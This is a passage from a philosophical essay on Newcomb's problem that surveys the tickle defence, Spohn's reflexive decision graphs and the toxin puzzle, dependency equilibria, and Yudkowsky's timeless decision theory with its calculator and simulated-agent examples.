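An undecided agent moves towards one box until her probability of taking both is about 0.031%. Below that, taking both becomes the better choice, so the probability rises again. She stays there, almost sure of taking one box but, in Skyrms's words, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". With these numbers, she becomes certain of taking both boxes only if she starts out more than about 99.97% sure that she will.

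Eells replied with a different model, in which the agent also feels some urgency to decide. Huttegger objects that urgency is not among the preferences EDT uses, so Eells had in effect proposed a new decision theory. It is also unclear why an agent in a hurry would settle on two boxes instead of one.

Huttegger's own repair changes the assumption about D. Skyrms made the gap depend on how certain the agent is of her act. Huttegger lets it shrink as she learns about her own inclinations, even if she is still undecided, and assumes that once it has closed it stays closed. Suppose that each round of reflection halves a gap of 80 points. Taking one box has the higher value for the first nine rounds, but after the tenth the gap is 0.08 points and taking both has the higher value. The agent may lean towards one box at first, but she ends up certain of taking both. Skyrms's stopping point is no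 longer stable, because an agent whose act is still evidence about what is in the box has a reason to keep deliberating even when the two acts are equally good.

This rescues Eells's conclusion, but with these payoffs EDT recommends two-boxing only if reflection removes more than 99.8% of the original gap. Huttegger shows that if self-knowledge removes the correlation, deliberation is no longer an obstacle to two-boxing. He does not claim that reflection always removes enough of it.

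### Acts she is sure she will not perform

At the end of this process the agent is certain that she will take both boxes, so EDT's value for taking one box is undefined, as it can be with a perfect predictor. Here self-knowledge alone causes the problem. If her motives and decision rule together determine her act, then once she learns them and works out what follows, she gives every other act probability zero.

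Huttegger uses continuity to assign a value to the state in which she gives one-boxing no probability, taking the limit over states in which she still gives it a tiny probability. That value depends on what one assumes about the nearby states. Many models of deliberation hold the two conditional probabilities fixed, at 90% and 10% for example, while the agent changes her mind about what she will do. The gap then stays at 80 points however close she comes to certainty, and deliberation almost always leads her to take one box. Huttegger rejects this assumption because an agent in Eells's argument learns about her beliefs and desires as well as her acts, but the mathematics does not settle which assumption is right.

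Some philosophers doubt that a deliberating agent can assign probabilities to her own acts. If they are right, the metatickle procedure cannot begin, because every step uses those probabilities.

### Influences that bypass motives

Jeffrey tried for a while to reach the same result without repeated recalculation. Under his rule, an agent should choose only "ratifiable" acts. An act is ratifiable if, supposing she has finally decided on it, no other act would be better. Suppose she has decided on one box. The predictor has then probably filled it, and if she took both boxes anyway, she would get $1,000 more. One-boxing is therefore not ratifiable, but two-boxing is. The rule separates the decision from the act and conditions on the decision.

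Bas van Fraassen suggested a counterexample, which Sobel works through. Two prisoners must each decide whether to confess. If both confess, they get four years each, and if neither does, they get one year each. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other gets ten years. Each thinks the other's choice will very likely match his own.

Suppose that one prisoner has decided to confess. Ordinarily the other has probably decided to confess too, so failing to confess would probably raise the first prisoner's sentence from four years to ten. But in van Fraassen's version, whatever might stop one prisoner from carrying out his decision would probably stop the other as well. If one fails to confess, the other has probably failed too, and both get one year. Confessing is therefore not ratifiable, but staying silent is. Jeffrey still thought that confessing was right, and by 1983 he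 had given up the ratifiability rule. In the diagram, arrows run directly from the shared influence to both acts, so knowing the decisions does not screen off one act from the other.

Sobel finds this version far-fetched, since a truck or a stroke that stopped one prisoner would have to stop the other. He prefers his own Popcorn Problem. A woman in a cinema would love some popcorn but is nearly sure it has sold out. She also believes that whenever there is popcorn, the word "popcorn" flashes on the screen too fast for her to notice, and that she is so suggestible that she will go to the lobby if and only if it flashes. Her going would therefore be a nearly certain sign of popcorn, so EDT recommends going. Sobel thinks she should obviously stay in her seat, because she is nearly sure there is no popcorn.

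Sobel grants Eells that repeated recalculation would eventually remove the correlation, but argues that this would not help the agent in the popcorn example. Her first calculation favours going, so she expects to go. She takes this as a sign that there is popcorn, which makes going look better still. In the end she is nearly sure that there is popcorn whether she goes or not, and she walks to a counter that has none. In Newcomb's problem this kind of error would not matter, because taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one, whatever the chance that the million is there. Sobel suspects that nobody would have tried the tickle defence if the standard example had lacked that feature.

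A defender of EDT can reply that the agent has misread her own leaning. It came from a calculation, which is not evidence that a word has flashed on the screen. If she keeps track of where her leaning came from, she has no reason to become more confident about the popcorn. This reply works only if she can distinguish the effects of her reasoning from the effects of the signal, which is difficult when she cannot notice the signal.

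*Chocolate Ice Cream After All?* discusses a similar case from Yudkowsky, in which the relevant desire is stipulated to be unconscious. Subjects in a blind trial drink one of two sodas. One soda creates a desire for chocolate ice cream and the other a desire for vanilla. Anyone who drank the chocolate soda receives $1,000,000, and anyone who then picks vanilla ice cream receives $1,000. If each soda is equally common and 90% of subjects pick the matching flavour, the expected payoff under EDT is $900,000 for chocolate and $101,000 for vanilla.

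One reader of the essay objected that subjects who chose using a decision theory would ignore the soda, so the correlation would disappear. The author replied that the soda might influence which decision theory a subject finds convincing. If so, a subject would have to know not only her beliefs and desires about ice cream and money, but also what had made her favour one way of reasoning over another.

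### How much self-knowledge to expect

David Lewis, one of the founders of CDT, accepted that the defence works for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought that a decision theory should also advise people whose choices are influenced by things other than their beliefs and desires, or who "cannot quite tell the strengths" of those beliefs and desires before they act. Eells himself wrote that a decision theory should be usable by less sophisticated agents.

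Huttegger replies that the aim is to compare the best versions of EDT and CDT, and that an agent cannot apply either theory without access to the beliefs and desires that the theory takes as inputs. This access need not be conscious. This answers part of the objection, but something other than these inputs may still influence an agent who has access to all of them.

He accepts that if the agent believes the predictor knows more about how she chooses than she does, her motives may not screen off her act from the prediction, and EDT may still recommend one box. He says such an agent does not act with "integrity", because she thinks something besides her beliefs, her desires and the decision rule she endorses affects her choice. He adds that a follower of CDT could be in the same uncomfortable position, although she would take both boxes anyway.

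But a very good predictor gives the agent a reason to believe that her choice is evidence about the box even when she knows her motives. By stipulation, the forecast in Newcomb's problem is reliable for the agent herself, whatever she already knows. If her motives fully screened off her act from the prediction, her choice would not be evidence about the box, and part of the stipulation would fail. So the defence is better read as an argument that an agent with complete self-knowledge never faces Newcomb's problem in its usual form. Not all of the defence's critics reject EDT. Huttegger lists Arif Ahmed both among those who dispute the defence's assumptions and among contemporary philosophers who lean towards EDT.

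### The same idea in timeless decision theory

Yudkowsky's theory, TDT, applies the tickle defense to the gene case but not to the predictor. He explains this in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* using the smoking version of the gene case. The agent treats her choice as the output of a computation and holds the computation's starting state fixed, including her utility function, which records what she wants. If that function gives smoking a positive value, she can already infer that she has the gene, and supposing a different output does not change that inference. She therefore smokes, and for the same reason she would chew the gum. Yudkowsky credits the idea to Eells and concedes that the theory as he formulated it does not cover an agent who cannot observe her own utility function.

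Holding the starting state fixed does not remove the link with the predictor. In TDT, the prediction depends on the output of the computation, which the agent does not yet know, so she still takes one box. She may know every belief and desire behind her choice without having worked out what they lead her to do. She could therefore still learn something about her choice from a completed simulation of her deliberation.

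## The decision itself as the common cause of act and prediction

Eells's diagram links the agent's decision situation (her beliefs, desires and resulting intention) to the prediction only through an unknown factor. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn drops this factor and draws an arrow directly from the decision situation to the prediction. The agent's decision then causes both her act and the prediction of it, and Spohn concludes that she should take one box.

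Spohn had defended two-boxing since 1976. When one-boxers asked why two-boxers were not rich, he gave the usual answer, that nobody can help it if a predictor rewards irrationality. He later found this answer "self-pitying". He set out the alternative in *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations* (2003) and presented it as a form of CDT in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*.

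### The toxin puzzle

Spohn thinks his case is easier to see in a puzzle that the philosopher Gregory Kavka published in 1983. One evening a scientist offers an agent $10,000 if, by midnight, she has formed the intention to drink a glass of toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make her feel awful for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A brain-reading machine, the "cerebroscope", checks whether she has the intention. The reward depends only on the machine's reading, so she keeps the money even if she doesn't drink the toxin.

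She would gladly put up with a few hours of sickness for $10,000. But by noon the machine has already given its verdict, and drinking would only make her ill. She can foresee this in the evening, so it seems that she cannot honestly intend to drink, and pretending will not fool the machine. The diagram behind this reasoning has two unconnected parts:

- drinking → sickness
- brain reading → reward

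The intention is missing, although it is the only thing the scientist is paying for. Its place in the diagram depends on when the agent decides. If she makes up her mind only at noon, her decision situation influences the drinking and nothing else, and she will leave the glass alone. If she makes up her mind before midnight, as the scientist asked, it influences the reading too:

- decision situation → drinking → sickness
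- decision situation → brain reading → reward

Every arrow here represents an ordinary cause that runs forward in time. If she would pay $500 to avoid the sickness, deciding to drink is worth $9,500 to her and deciding not to drink is worth nothing, so she decides to drink. In Spohn's account, she empties the glass at noon without further thought.

This works only if being decided has a strong meaning, which for Spohn includes intending to keep to the decision and refusing to reopen the question. Someone who plans in the evening to think again at noon has not yet decided. Spohn acknowledges the influence of Edward McClennen's theory of "resolute choice", in which an agent can rationally carry out a plan because she has adopted it, even if she would choose differently starting afresh. Readers who think that the agent is always free to ask at noon whether drinking is worth it will probably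 reject Spohn's solution.

### Decisions, acts and side effects

The same arrangement in Newcomb's problem is:

- decision situation → act → payoff
- decision situation → prediction → contents of the box → payoff

If the agent's decision influences the forecast in this way, deciding to take one box probably causes a million dollars to be put in it. Spohn sees no difference between this case and the toxin case. The agent should decide on one box and then take it when she stands in front of the boxes.

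The proposal depends on separating the decision from the act. Spohn complains that most of the literature blurs the two by calling the act node a "choice" or "decision" node. In his diagrams an act is something the agent physically does, such as picking up a box, and a decision node stands for the state of mind that causes it. He calls a diagram with both a *reflexive decision graph*, because the agent reflects on her own deciding and includes it among the causes. All the remaining variables, such as the prediction and the payoff, are "occurrence nodes". Besides the usual requirements for a causal diagram, he imposes two more:

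- Each act node has exactly one direct cause, which is a decision node.
- Each decision node is a direct cause of at least one act.

The first requirement means that an agent's genes or childhood can affect what she does only by affecting what she decides. It may also seem to rule out changes of mind. Spohn imagines a woman who sincerely promises to marry a man and two weeks later is just as firmly set against it, so that she has decided twice about the same act. He replies that the graph represents how things look to the agent when she decides, and that if she already expects to decide again later, she has not really decided the first time.

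He rejects three further restrictions on decisions. One decision may settle a whole series of acts. It may come long before the act, as when people plan a holiday months ahead. It may also have effects other than acts, and he says his entire argument "stands and falls" with this possibility. He finds plenty of support for it in daily life. We read people's intentions in their faces and gestures as well as in what they do, and find it eerie when someone gives nothing away. The cerebroscope is a more accurate way of reading intentions.

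Finally, Spohn requires that the agent know her present decision situation, so that situation has probability 1 in the full model. He takes this condition from Eells, for whom it led to two-boxing. It would also lead to two-boxing in Spohn's graph if he kept it when calculating the value of each act.

### Removing the decision node

An agent working out what to do compares acts and does not usually list her own decision among the facts to consider. Spohn therefore converts the reflexive graph into an ordinary one she can use for this comparison. He removes the decision node, adds arrows to make up for its absence, and then deletes every arrow into the act, as an intervention would.

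The added arrows follow a general rule for simplifying causal diagrams. If the removed variable stood between two others, an arrow now joins those two directly. If it was their common cause, they are still correlated, so they need an arrow as well, and it normally runs from the earlier variable to the later one. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction comes before the act, so the rule gives

prediction → act

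This arrow runs into the act, so the next step deletes it. The prediction is then independent of the act, and taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one.

Spohn changes the rule for this one case. When he removes the node for the agent's present decision, he draws the arrow from the act to each of the decision's other effects, whatever their order in time:

act → prediction

The deletion step leaves this arrow in place, because it does not run into the act. To see how much depends on its direction, suppose that half of all agents decide on one box, that they always do what they have decided, and that the predictor reads decisions with 99% accuracy:

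| | Usual time-ordered rule | Spohn's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow after removing the decision node | prediction → act | act → prediction |
| After deleting arrows into the act | no arrow | act → prediction |
| Probability of a full box if she takes one | 50% | 99% |
| Probability of a full box if she takes both | 50% | 1% |
| Value of one box | $500,000 | $990,000 |
| Value of both boxes | $501,000 | $11,000 |

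Before the deletion, both arrows fit exactly the same probabilities, with the act and the prediction matching in 99% of cases. No record of past games, however long, could therefore show which arrow is correct, so Spohn needs some other reason for his choice.

He also needs the decision to vary. If the agent's decision situation kept its probability of 1, the arrow would have no correlation to represent. So when he removes the node, he also removes her certainty that she is in that situation and everything that follows from that certainty, including her confidence about what she will do. He argues that this removes nothing relevant to the decision, because the fuller model adds only her belief that she is in this situation and its consequences.

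### Spohn's defence of the backward arrow

When a simplified diagram leaves out the decision, Spohn takes an arrow from the later act to the earlier prediction to represent their common cause. An arrow in such a diagram can stand for a direct influence, an influence through an omitted variable, or an omitted common cause. Only the last is possible here, since the other two would require backward causation, which Spohn calls absurd. He calls the arrow a "shadow arrow", a trace of the missing decision node. The full graph, which shows what causes what, includes that node and has no backward arrows.

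This explains why the arrow is harmless but not why it should start at the act. Spohn's argument for starting it there is that timing should make no difference. A decision may have side effects both before and after the act, all related to the act in the same way, through the decision. Yet the usual rule keeps the arrows from the act to the later effects and removes those to the earlier ones.

If the diagram for the toxin puzzle has a node for the machine's printout but none for the scan, the usual rule makes the agent's choice depend on when the machine prints its verdict, which should not matter. If it prints at 11 a.m., an hour before she is due to drink, we draw an arrow from the printout to the drinking and then delete it, so she should refuse the toxin. If it prints the same verdict at 1 p.m., the arrow runs from the drinking to the printout and we keep it, so she should drink. Spohn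 concludes that all such arrows must start at the act, since that is the only uniform way to preserve the information that the act and the side effects have a common cause.

The argument is right that timing should not matter, but there is another way to treat early and late effects alike. One can first delete the arrow from the decision to the act, and then remove the decision node. The printout is then independent of the drinking at both 11 a.m. and 1 p.m., and the agent refuses the toxin in both cases. A two-boxer would call this order correct, because an intervention on the act should leave the act's causes unchanged. She does not want to preserve information about the common cause, which she regards as irrelevant to what the act can achieve.

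So the backward arrow depends on a further assumption, that an agent comparing two acts is also comparing the decisions that would lead to them. This is plausible if she is making the decision now and it has not yet influenced anything. But she could then also skip the reduction and compare the decisions directly in the full graph, as in the toxin calculation.

### Three stories about smoking

Spohn insists that he remains within CDT, even though using a correlation between the act and the prediction sounds like EDT. He says that two-boxing cannot define CDT, and he explains how his view differs from EDT with three stories about smoking.

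In the true story, smoking causes cancer, so one should not smoke. In the familiar story of harmless smoking and a gene that causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, Spohn agrees with other followers of CDT that someone with the desire should go ahead and smoke. He then adds a story of his own, in which smoking is again harmless but the desire to smoke itself causes cancer by a separate route:

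- desire → smoking
- desire → cancer

In this case, he says, a rational person should not even have the desire, and so should not smoke. The correlation between smoking and cancer counts here because it comes from the agent's own decision situation, which has cancer as a side effect, whereas a correlation that comes from a gene does not count. EDT does not distinguish between the two without some further argument, such as the tickle defence.

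The third story also shows a weakness in treating the decision situation as a single node, because that node includes both desires and intentions. People can usually form or drop an intention by deciding to, but they cannot drop a craving that way. An agent who finds that she wants to smoke has already suffered whatever harm the desire does, so she gains nothing by abstaining. Spohn's verdict therefore suits a person whose desires respond to reasons as intentions do. The toxin puzzle avoids this difficulty because the machine detects an intention. Newcomb's problem avoids it only if the predictor also detects something that the agent settles by deciding, rather than a trait that makes her likely to decide one way.

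### Committed all along

In the toxin puzzle, the scientist asks the agent to decide before midnight. Newcomb's problem has no such requirement, and the agent may first hear about the boxes after the predictor has made the prediction. If she deliberates and decides only then, her decision comes too late to influence the prediction, so Spohn's graph does not describe her situation.

Spohn replies that she may begin to deliberate at the boxes without *deciding* there. Perhaps she was committed to one box all along, and she only discovers this by deliberating. A predictor could have detected this commitment by observing how consistently rational she was. He compares it to the belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, which most people hold without having considered the question. He also thinks people often learn through introspection that they had made up their minds before they began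 to reflect. He concedes that this sounds strange and "may be the weak part" of his account, but maintains that it is the only weak part.

The comparison with beliefs makes it more credible that an agent can have a commitment she has never considered, but it does not show that the commitment is to one box. A lifelong follower of standard CDT has been just as consistent, and by the same reasoning she would discover at the boxes that she was committed to taking two. Spohn says that an agent is committed to one box "simply by being rational", but this assumes that rationality requires one-boxing, which the graph was supposed to establish.

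Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, offer a "friendly amendment" that treats a decision as an extended process whose first stage influences the predictor and whose last stage is the act. The agent may change her mind several times in between. They argue that a rational person's states of mind fit together over time, so the stages are not independent.

They compare the process to a golf swing. Instructors insist on a good follow-through, even though the ball has already left the club, because a golfer cannot perform the two halves of the swing separately. A golfer with a sore shoulder might reason that the shot is already good or bad by the time of the follow-through, so she should always stop there to spare her shoulder. If she acts on this reasoning, she will hit one bad shot after another. Her argument has the same form as the dominance argument for taking both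 boxes.

Someone who plans to stop her swing just after contact hits badly because the plan affects her swing before she reaches the ball. If she swings normally and a sudden twinge stops her after contact, the shot is unaffected. A two-boxer can likewise argue that an unplanned change of mind after the prediction doesn't affect the prediction. Viger and colleagues reply that the predictor can detect signs of such changes too. They describe a player who convinces herself that she will take one box, infers that she must also have convinced the predictor, and takes both at the last moment. If every player did this, they say, the predictor would still be right 99% of the time, because the reasoning that leads to the switch is part of what it detects.

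For the same reason, they reject the claim that a one-boxer who won the million would have won $1,001,000 by taking both boxes. David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals supports that claim because it holds the past fixed and lets a small miracle change the choice. They object that such a miracle would make a settled one-boxer take both boxes against her own psychological history. They say that if she had taken both, earlier facts about her would have been different and the opaque box would have been empty. But they agree that a friend who steps in at the last minute for a sick player should take both boxes, since the predictor never studied the friend.

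The amendment makes it more plausible that something like a decision preceded the forecast, but it does not cover every predictor. Suppose the predictor made its forecast centuries before the agent was born. Viger and colleagues say that it would then have foreseen the causal chain leading to her choice, and that only the very end of this chain consists of her states of mind. No stage of her decision would then precede the prediction, so an arrow from the decision to the prediction would run backward in time even in the full graph, which Spohn does not allow. The common cause would have to be something else, either an earlier physical state or, as Yudkowsky proposes, an abstract computation.

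Two other replies accept Spohn's conclusion, one-boxing, but reach it differently. Poellinger (2013), in *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb’s Paradox*, adds links to the causal diagram that explicitly represent knowledge rather than causation, which he considers closer to Nozick's story. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, believes Spohn's theory is equivalent to his own, in which the common cause is the agent's policy.

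Barnett finds Spohn's version harder to use. Each value of Spohn's decision node is a whole decision problem, with its own diagram, probabilities and utilities, whereas the values of a policy node are plain statements, such as "she takes one box in this problem". Spohn also only sketches the rule connecting decision situations to acts, and admits that he does not know the general rule. This gap matters most when an agent faces a series of decisions. With one decision and one act, as in both of Spohn's examples, he can use ordinary expected utility after removing the decision node.

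### Dependency equilibria in the prisoner's dilemma

Spohn's original aim was to show that cooperation can be rational in the prisoner's dilemma when the players meet only once. Spohn (2007), in *Dependency Equilibria*, uses these payoffs, with Ann's first in each pair:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Ann defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever Bob does, Ann gains 1 by defecting, and the same is true for Bob. Joint defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the standard CDT verdict for psychological twins is that both should defect, because each twin's cooperation is good evidence of the other's but does not cause it.

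In a *dependency equilibrium*, the players' acts may be correlated, and each player judges an act by what the other will probably do *given* that act. If u is Ann's utility, every act a that she performs with positive probability must do at least as well as any alternative a′:

Σ_b Pr(b | a) · u(a, b) ≥ Σ_b Pr(b | a′) · u(a′, b)

The corresponding condition holds for Bob. Suppose that each cooperates half the time, and that Bob cooperates with probability 3/4 if Ann does and 1/4 if she doesn't. Ann's expected payoff is 3/4 × 2 = 1.5 if she cooperates and 1/4 × 3 + 3/4 × 1 = 1.5 if she defects. The two acts are equally good for her, and the same is true for Bob, so this is an equilibrium. It belongs to a family of equilibria in which each player cooperates with some probability x and expects a payoff of 1 + x. The family runs from x = 0, where both always defect and get 1, to x = 1, where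 both always cooperate and get 2. Spohn shows that no dependency equilibrium in this game is better for either player than joint cooperation.

When both players always cooperate, defection has probability zero, so its value is undefined, as it was for an agent certain of her own act. Spohn therefore uses a series of distributions in which every act has some positive probability. If Ann's rare defections coincide with Bob's, defecting is worth 1 to her and cooperating is worth 2, but if Bob nearly always cooperates even when she defects, defecting is worth almost 3. Joint cooperation meets Spohn's definition because only *some* suitable series has to exist, but this doesn't show that Ann should expect Bob's defections to coincide with hers. According to *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025), a slightly stricter definition for such boundary cases would exclude some Nash equilibria. Under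 Spohn's definition, every Nash equilibrium in a two-player game qualifies, including joint defection, and he claims only that cooperation is a rational possibility.

Other philosophers had argued more directly that two people in the same situation will act alike, so they can only both cooperate or both defect, and cooperating is better. Spohn accepts the conclusion but objects that joint defection also satisfies the principle that similar situations produce similar acts, and that the argument is hard to apply when the players' situations differ.

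Spohn thought of dependency equilibria in 1982 but put them aside because they seemed to require Ann's act to influence Bob's and Bob's to influence Ann's. He later answered that the players' decision situations are "somehow jointly caused" and entangled, which gives their acts a common cause. In a later paper also called *Dependency Equilibria*, Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus likewise keep the players' choices causally independent and drop only the assumption that they are probabilistically independent.

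It is less clear that the reflexive graphs support this. If a shared cause lies behind both decision situations, the diagram is

- shared cause → Ann's decision situation → Ann's act
- shared cause → Bob's decision situation → Bob's act

This diagram has the shape of Eells's, not of Spohn's for Newcomb's problem. Ann's decision situation affects only her own act, so Spohn's rule for removing it adds no arrow from her act to any of Bob's variables, and she should defect. The rule would favour cooperation only if her deciding influenced Bob's. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) reads Spohn as locating the common cause in earlier causal interactions between the players. Such interactions could provide a common cause for two people who assessed each other face to face while deciding, but not for two copies of one agent who deliberate in separate rooms and never interact.

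## An unfinished computation as the common cause of original and copy

Two copies of an agent who deliberate in separate rooms make two decisions, so neither decision can be the common cause of both acts. The copies share a starting state, but someone who has examined that state completely may still be unable to tell what either copy will do, and yet be sure that both will do the same thing. Yudkowsky concludes that a diagram containing only physical causes is incomplete, and he adds a latent node for the result of the deliberation that both copies carry out. He introduces the idea with two calculators, which have no motives or intentions to complicate the example.

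### Two calculators and one product

One calculator is in Mongolia and the other is on Neptune, like the dice. At 5 p.m. on Tuesday, each will multiply 678 by 987 and display the answer, and again no signal could travel between them in time. Before then, an observer visits both places and inspects each calculator transistor by transistor. She checks that it works and that it holds the numbers 678 and 987, but she does not do the multiplication. A trustworthy source tells her that the answer is either 669186 or 669168, and she gives each a probability of 50%.

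The physical diagram is:

- factory → Mongolian calculator → Mongolian display
- factory → Neptunian calculator → Neptunian display

The factory explains why the two calculators are alike, but not why the observer is certain that their displays will match. She already knows the state of both, so with the factory as the only common cause, the Markov condition would make the displays independent for her. The chance that both show 669186 would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%, and the chance that they show different numbers would be 50%. She is certain of a match because 678 × 987 has the same answer in Mongolia and on Neptune.

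Yudkowsky keeps the physical nodes and adds one for what he calls the "Platonic output" of the computation, with an arrow to each display. Write F for the factory, Cₘ and Cₙ for the states of the Mongolian and Neptunian calculators, Oₚ for the output of the computation, and Oₘ and Oₙ for the displays:

- F = f₁(u₁)
- Cₘ = f₂(F)
- Cₙ = f₃(F)
- Oₚ = f₄(u₄)
- Oₘ = f₅(Oₚ, Cₘ)
- Oₙ = f₆(Oₚ, Cₙ)

The error term u₁ covers everything that influenced the factory. The term u₄ represents only the observer's ignorance of what the product is, since nothing in the world makes the product vary. The two terms are independent because learning about the factory would not help her multiply. Under f₅, the Mongolian display matches Oₚ if the calculator works and holds the right numbers, and shows something else if the calculator is broken.

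Both displays now show 669186 exactly when the product is 669186, so the chance that they both show it is 50%. Reichenbach's formula for the excess over chance gives the missing 25 percentage points as 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 0.25.

The node has to stand for a computation, not an algorithm. Multiplication is an algorithm, and its output depends on the numbers being multiplied. "Multiply by 987" is still an algorithm, because it needs another number. Both numbers must be specified before there is a single output that could appear on both displays.

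Yudkowsky compares the two diagrams by the bets they would lead the observer to accept:

| Bet | Price | Value without the output node | Value with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 if Mongolia shows 669186 | $1 | $5 | $5 |
| $10 if Neptune shows 669168 | $1 | $5 | $5 |
| $100 if Mongolia shows 669186 and Neptune shows 669168 | $0.10 | $25 | $0 |
| $2.10 if Mongolia shows 669186 or Neptune shows 669168 | $2 | about $1.58 | $2.10 |

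With the physical diagram, she would buy the third bet, which can never win. She would refuse the fourth, which would earn her 10 cents. The fourth bet always wins because Mongolia shows the product if it is 669186, and Neptune shows it if it is 669168.

In other respects the new node behaves like the envelope in the dice example. If the observer does the multiplication on a hand calculator, she learns what both distant displays will show. Suppose radiation damage gives each display an independent 1% chance of showing the wrong one of the two numbers. Once she knows the product, an error on Neptune is not evidence of an error in Mongolia. If she doesn't know the product, and two calculators show 669186 while a third shows 669168, she can conclude with 99% probability that it is 669186.

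She learns the product from a physical process that she trusts to compute it, whether she uses a calculator, pencil and paper, or her own head. She never observes the node itself, so Yudkowsky treats the output of every computation as latent.

He contrasts the example with dice, where inspecting all the physical causes does remove the correlation. The contrast is less sharp than he makes it. If physics fully determines how a die tumbles, then predicting the result from the exact starting conditions is also a computation, and a second die thrown in exactly the same way would land on the same number. The dice in Mongolia and on Neptune are independent because they start from different conditions, so no single unfinished computation determines both results.

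### Probabilities for arithmetic

The observer gives a probability of 50% to a claim that is either necessarily true or necessarily false. This probability measures the observer's ignorance, as in the two examples below. Some statisticians would object that 678 × 987 is a fixed number and not a random variable. Yudkowsky replies that a die roll is also fixed once someone has written it down and sealed it in an envelope. He borrows another example from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, in which someone draws a ball from a churning barrel of 30 red and 10 white balls. Physics may well determine which ball comes out, but we give red a probability of 75% because we cannot follow the collisions.

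His stronger reply applies only to decision theory, which needs a number to put into the formula for expected utility. A gunman could make the observer choose between two gambles. In the first, he shoots her if the product is 669186. In the second, he shoots her unless a fair coin lands heads four times in a row, so she dies with a probability of 15/16. She should choose the first. The product is 669186, so she would die, but she could not have known that without doing the multiplication. Her choices among many such gambles would show that she gives the claim that the product is 669186 a probability of about 50%.

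Yudkowsky also appeals to the Dutch book argument, according to which anyone whose beliefs break the rules of probability will accept a set of bets that is guaranteed to lose. This appeal is awkward because the argument, taken strictly, also counts against the observer's 50% probability that the product is 669186. Suppose she sells, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the product is 669186. Since the product could not have been anything else, she is guaranteed to lose 50 cents.

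Ian Hacking's *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967) relaxed the standard by making what counts as possible depend on what the person knows. In 1983 Daniel Garber proposed giving probabilities to claims such as "A logically implies B", so that a person could learn them like any other fact. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026), on the limits of inductive logics that a computer could carry out, cites both.

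Yudkowsky gives no rule for assigning probabilities to the possible results of an unfinished calculation, and suggests asking a mathematician. His argument does not depend on the exact probabilities. If the observer were 90% sure the result was 669186, the physical diagram would still imply an 18% chance that the displays disagree.

The probabilities in the diagram can be physical or subjective. Each working calculator with those numbers has a physical chance of 1 of showing 669186, so the displays are trivially independent and the physical diagram needs no repair. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that decision theorists often call their probabilities subjective without saying how these differ from objective ones. The distinction matters here because the output node belongs only in a diagram of what somebody believes. An agent making a choice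 needs that kind of diagram, since she can only act on the beliefs she has.

### Andy at 7 a.m. and 8 a.m.

A decision can take the place of the product if two physical processes carry out exactly the same deliberation. Nobody can yet copy the full state of a human brain, and heat makes neurons slightly unpredictable. Yudkowsky therefore imagines Andy, a human mind that runs on a computer. Pseudo-random numbers, generated by a fixed rule, replace the thermal noise, and the environment provides the same sights and sounds on every run.

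In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to work similarly, by simulating the participant's thoughts. Neal thinks less accurate prediction needs only statistical patterns that probably exist already.

Andy arrives at 7 a.m., and the predictor copies him at once. It runs the copy through the experiment, including a recorded message that the contents of the opaque box are already fixed. It then fills the box or leaves it empty, depending on what the copy chose. At 8 a.m. the original Andy, who has heard the same message, makes his own choice. The diagram is:

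- Andy's state at 7 a.m. → simulation's choice → contents of the box → payoff
- Andy's state at 7 a.m. → Andy's choice at 8 a.m. → payoff
- output of Andy's deliberation → simulation's choice
- output of Andy's deliberation → Andy's choice at 8 a.m.

Suppose an observer has a complete record of Andy's state at 7 a.m. but no computer that can run it. She is in the same position as the observer with a map of every neuron who cannot finish the calculation. She guesses that Andy will take one box with a probability of 60%. With and without the output node, the diagram gives her these probabilities:

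| | Without the output node | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Andy takes one box and it is full | 36% | 60% |
| Andy takes one box and it is empty | 24% | 0% |
| Andy takes both and the opaque box is full | 24% | 0% |
| Andy takes both and the opaque box is empty | 16% | 40% |

Without the node, she must expect Andy and his simulation to disagree almost half the time. But unless the hardware fails, they can't disagree, just as the two calculators can't. If she sees a printout of the simulation's choice, she learns what Andy will do, even though she already knew the only physical cause the two choices share. Full knowledge of that cause screens off a copy from its original only for someone who also knows what follows from it.

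The diagram needs both common causes. The 7 a.m. state explains why the two processes carry out the same deliberation, and the output node represents its result. Because a computation has no date, the output node could also influence a forecast made centuries before the agent's birth without an arrow that runs backward in time, which Spohn's decision node could not do. We would still need a physical explanation of how such an early predictor came to run the right computation.

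Andy also need not have been committed to his choice all along, contrary to what Spohn supposes. Neal objects to Spohn, and to Viger and colleagues, that people can reconsider a view and reach a quite different conclusion. Andy can do this too, and if he changes his mind halfway through, the simulation made the same change.

Yudkowsky defends diagrams that show the causes of an agent's own choice, which may look odd because an intervention deletes those causes. He argues that medical researchers already allow for the causes of their own decisions. They assign patients to treatments by flipping coins because their own judgement might favour, say, the healthier patients. A pseudo-random program works as well as a coin. But if researchers use the same program with the same starting number for two trials on the same patients, the two assignments will match, and nobody will be able to tell the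 two drugs' effects apart. Someone who knew the program and the starting number, but had not run the program, could still learn one assignment from the other.

Yudkowsky wants Andy to use the same diagram for himself that an observer would use. He notes that a follower of CDT will infer what is in the box from another player's choice but will treat her own choice as independent of the contents. Whether she is right depends on which node she should treat as her choice. The diagram only assigns probabilities, and Yudkowsky says one can accept it without accepting TDT.

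### Known motives, unfinished deliberation

Suppose now that Andy knows all his beliefs and desires and the decision rule he follows, but has not finished working out what they imply. Call this knowledge T. According to Eells, T should make a full box equally probable whichever act Andy chooses. But for Andy

Pr(full | one box, T) = 1

Pr(full | two boxes, T) = 0

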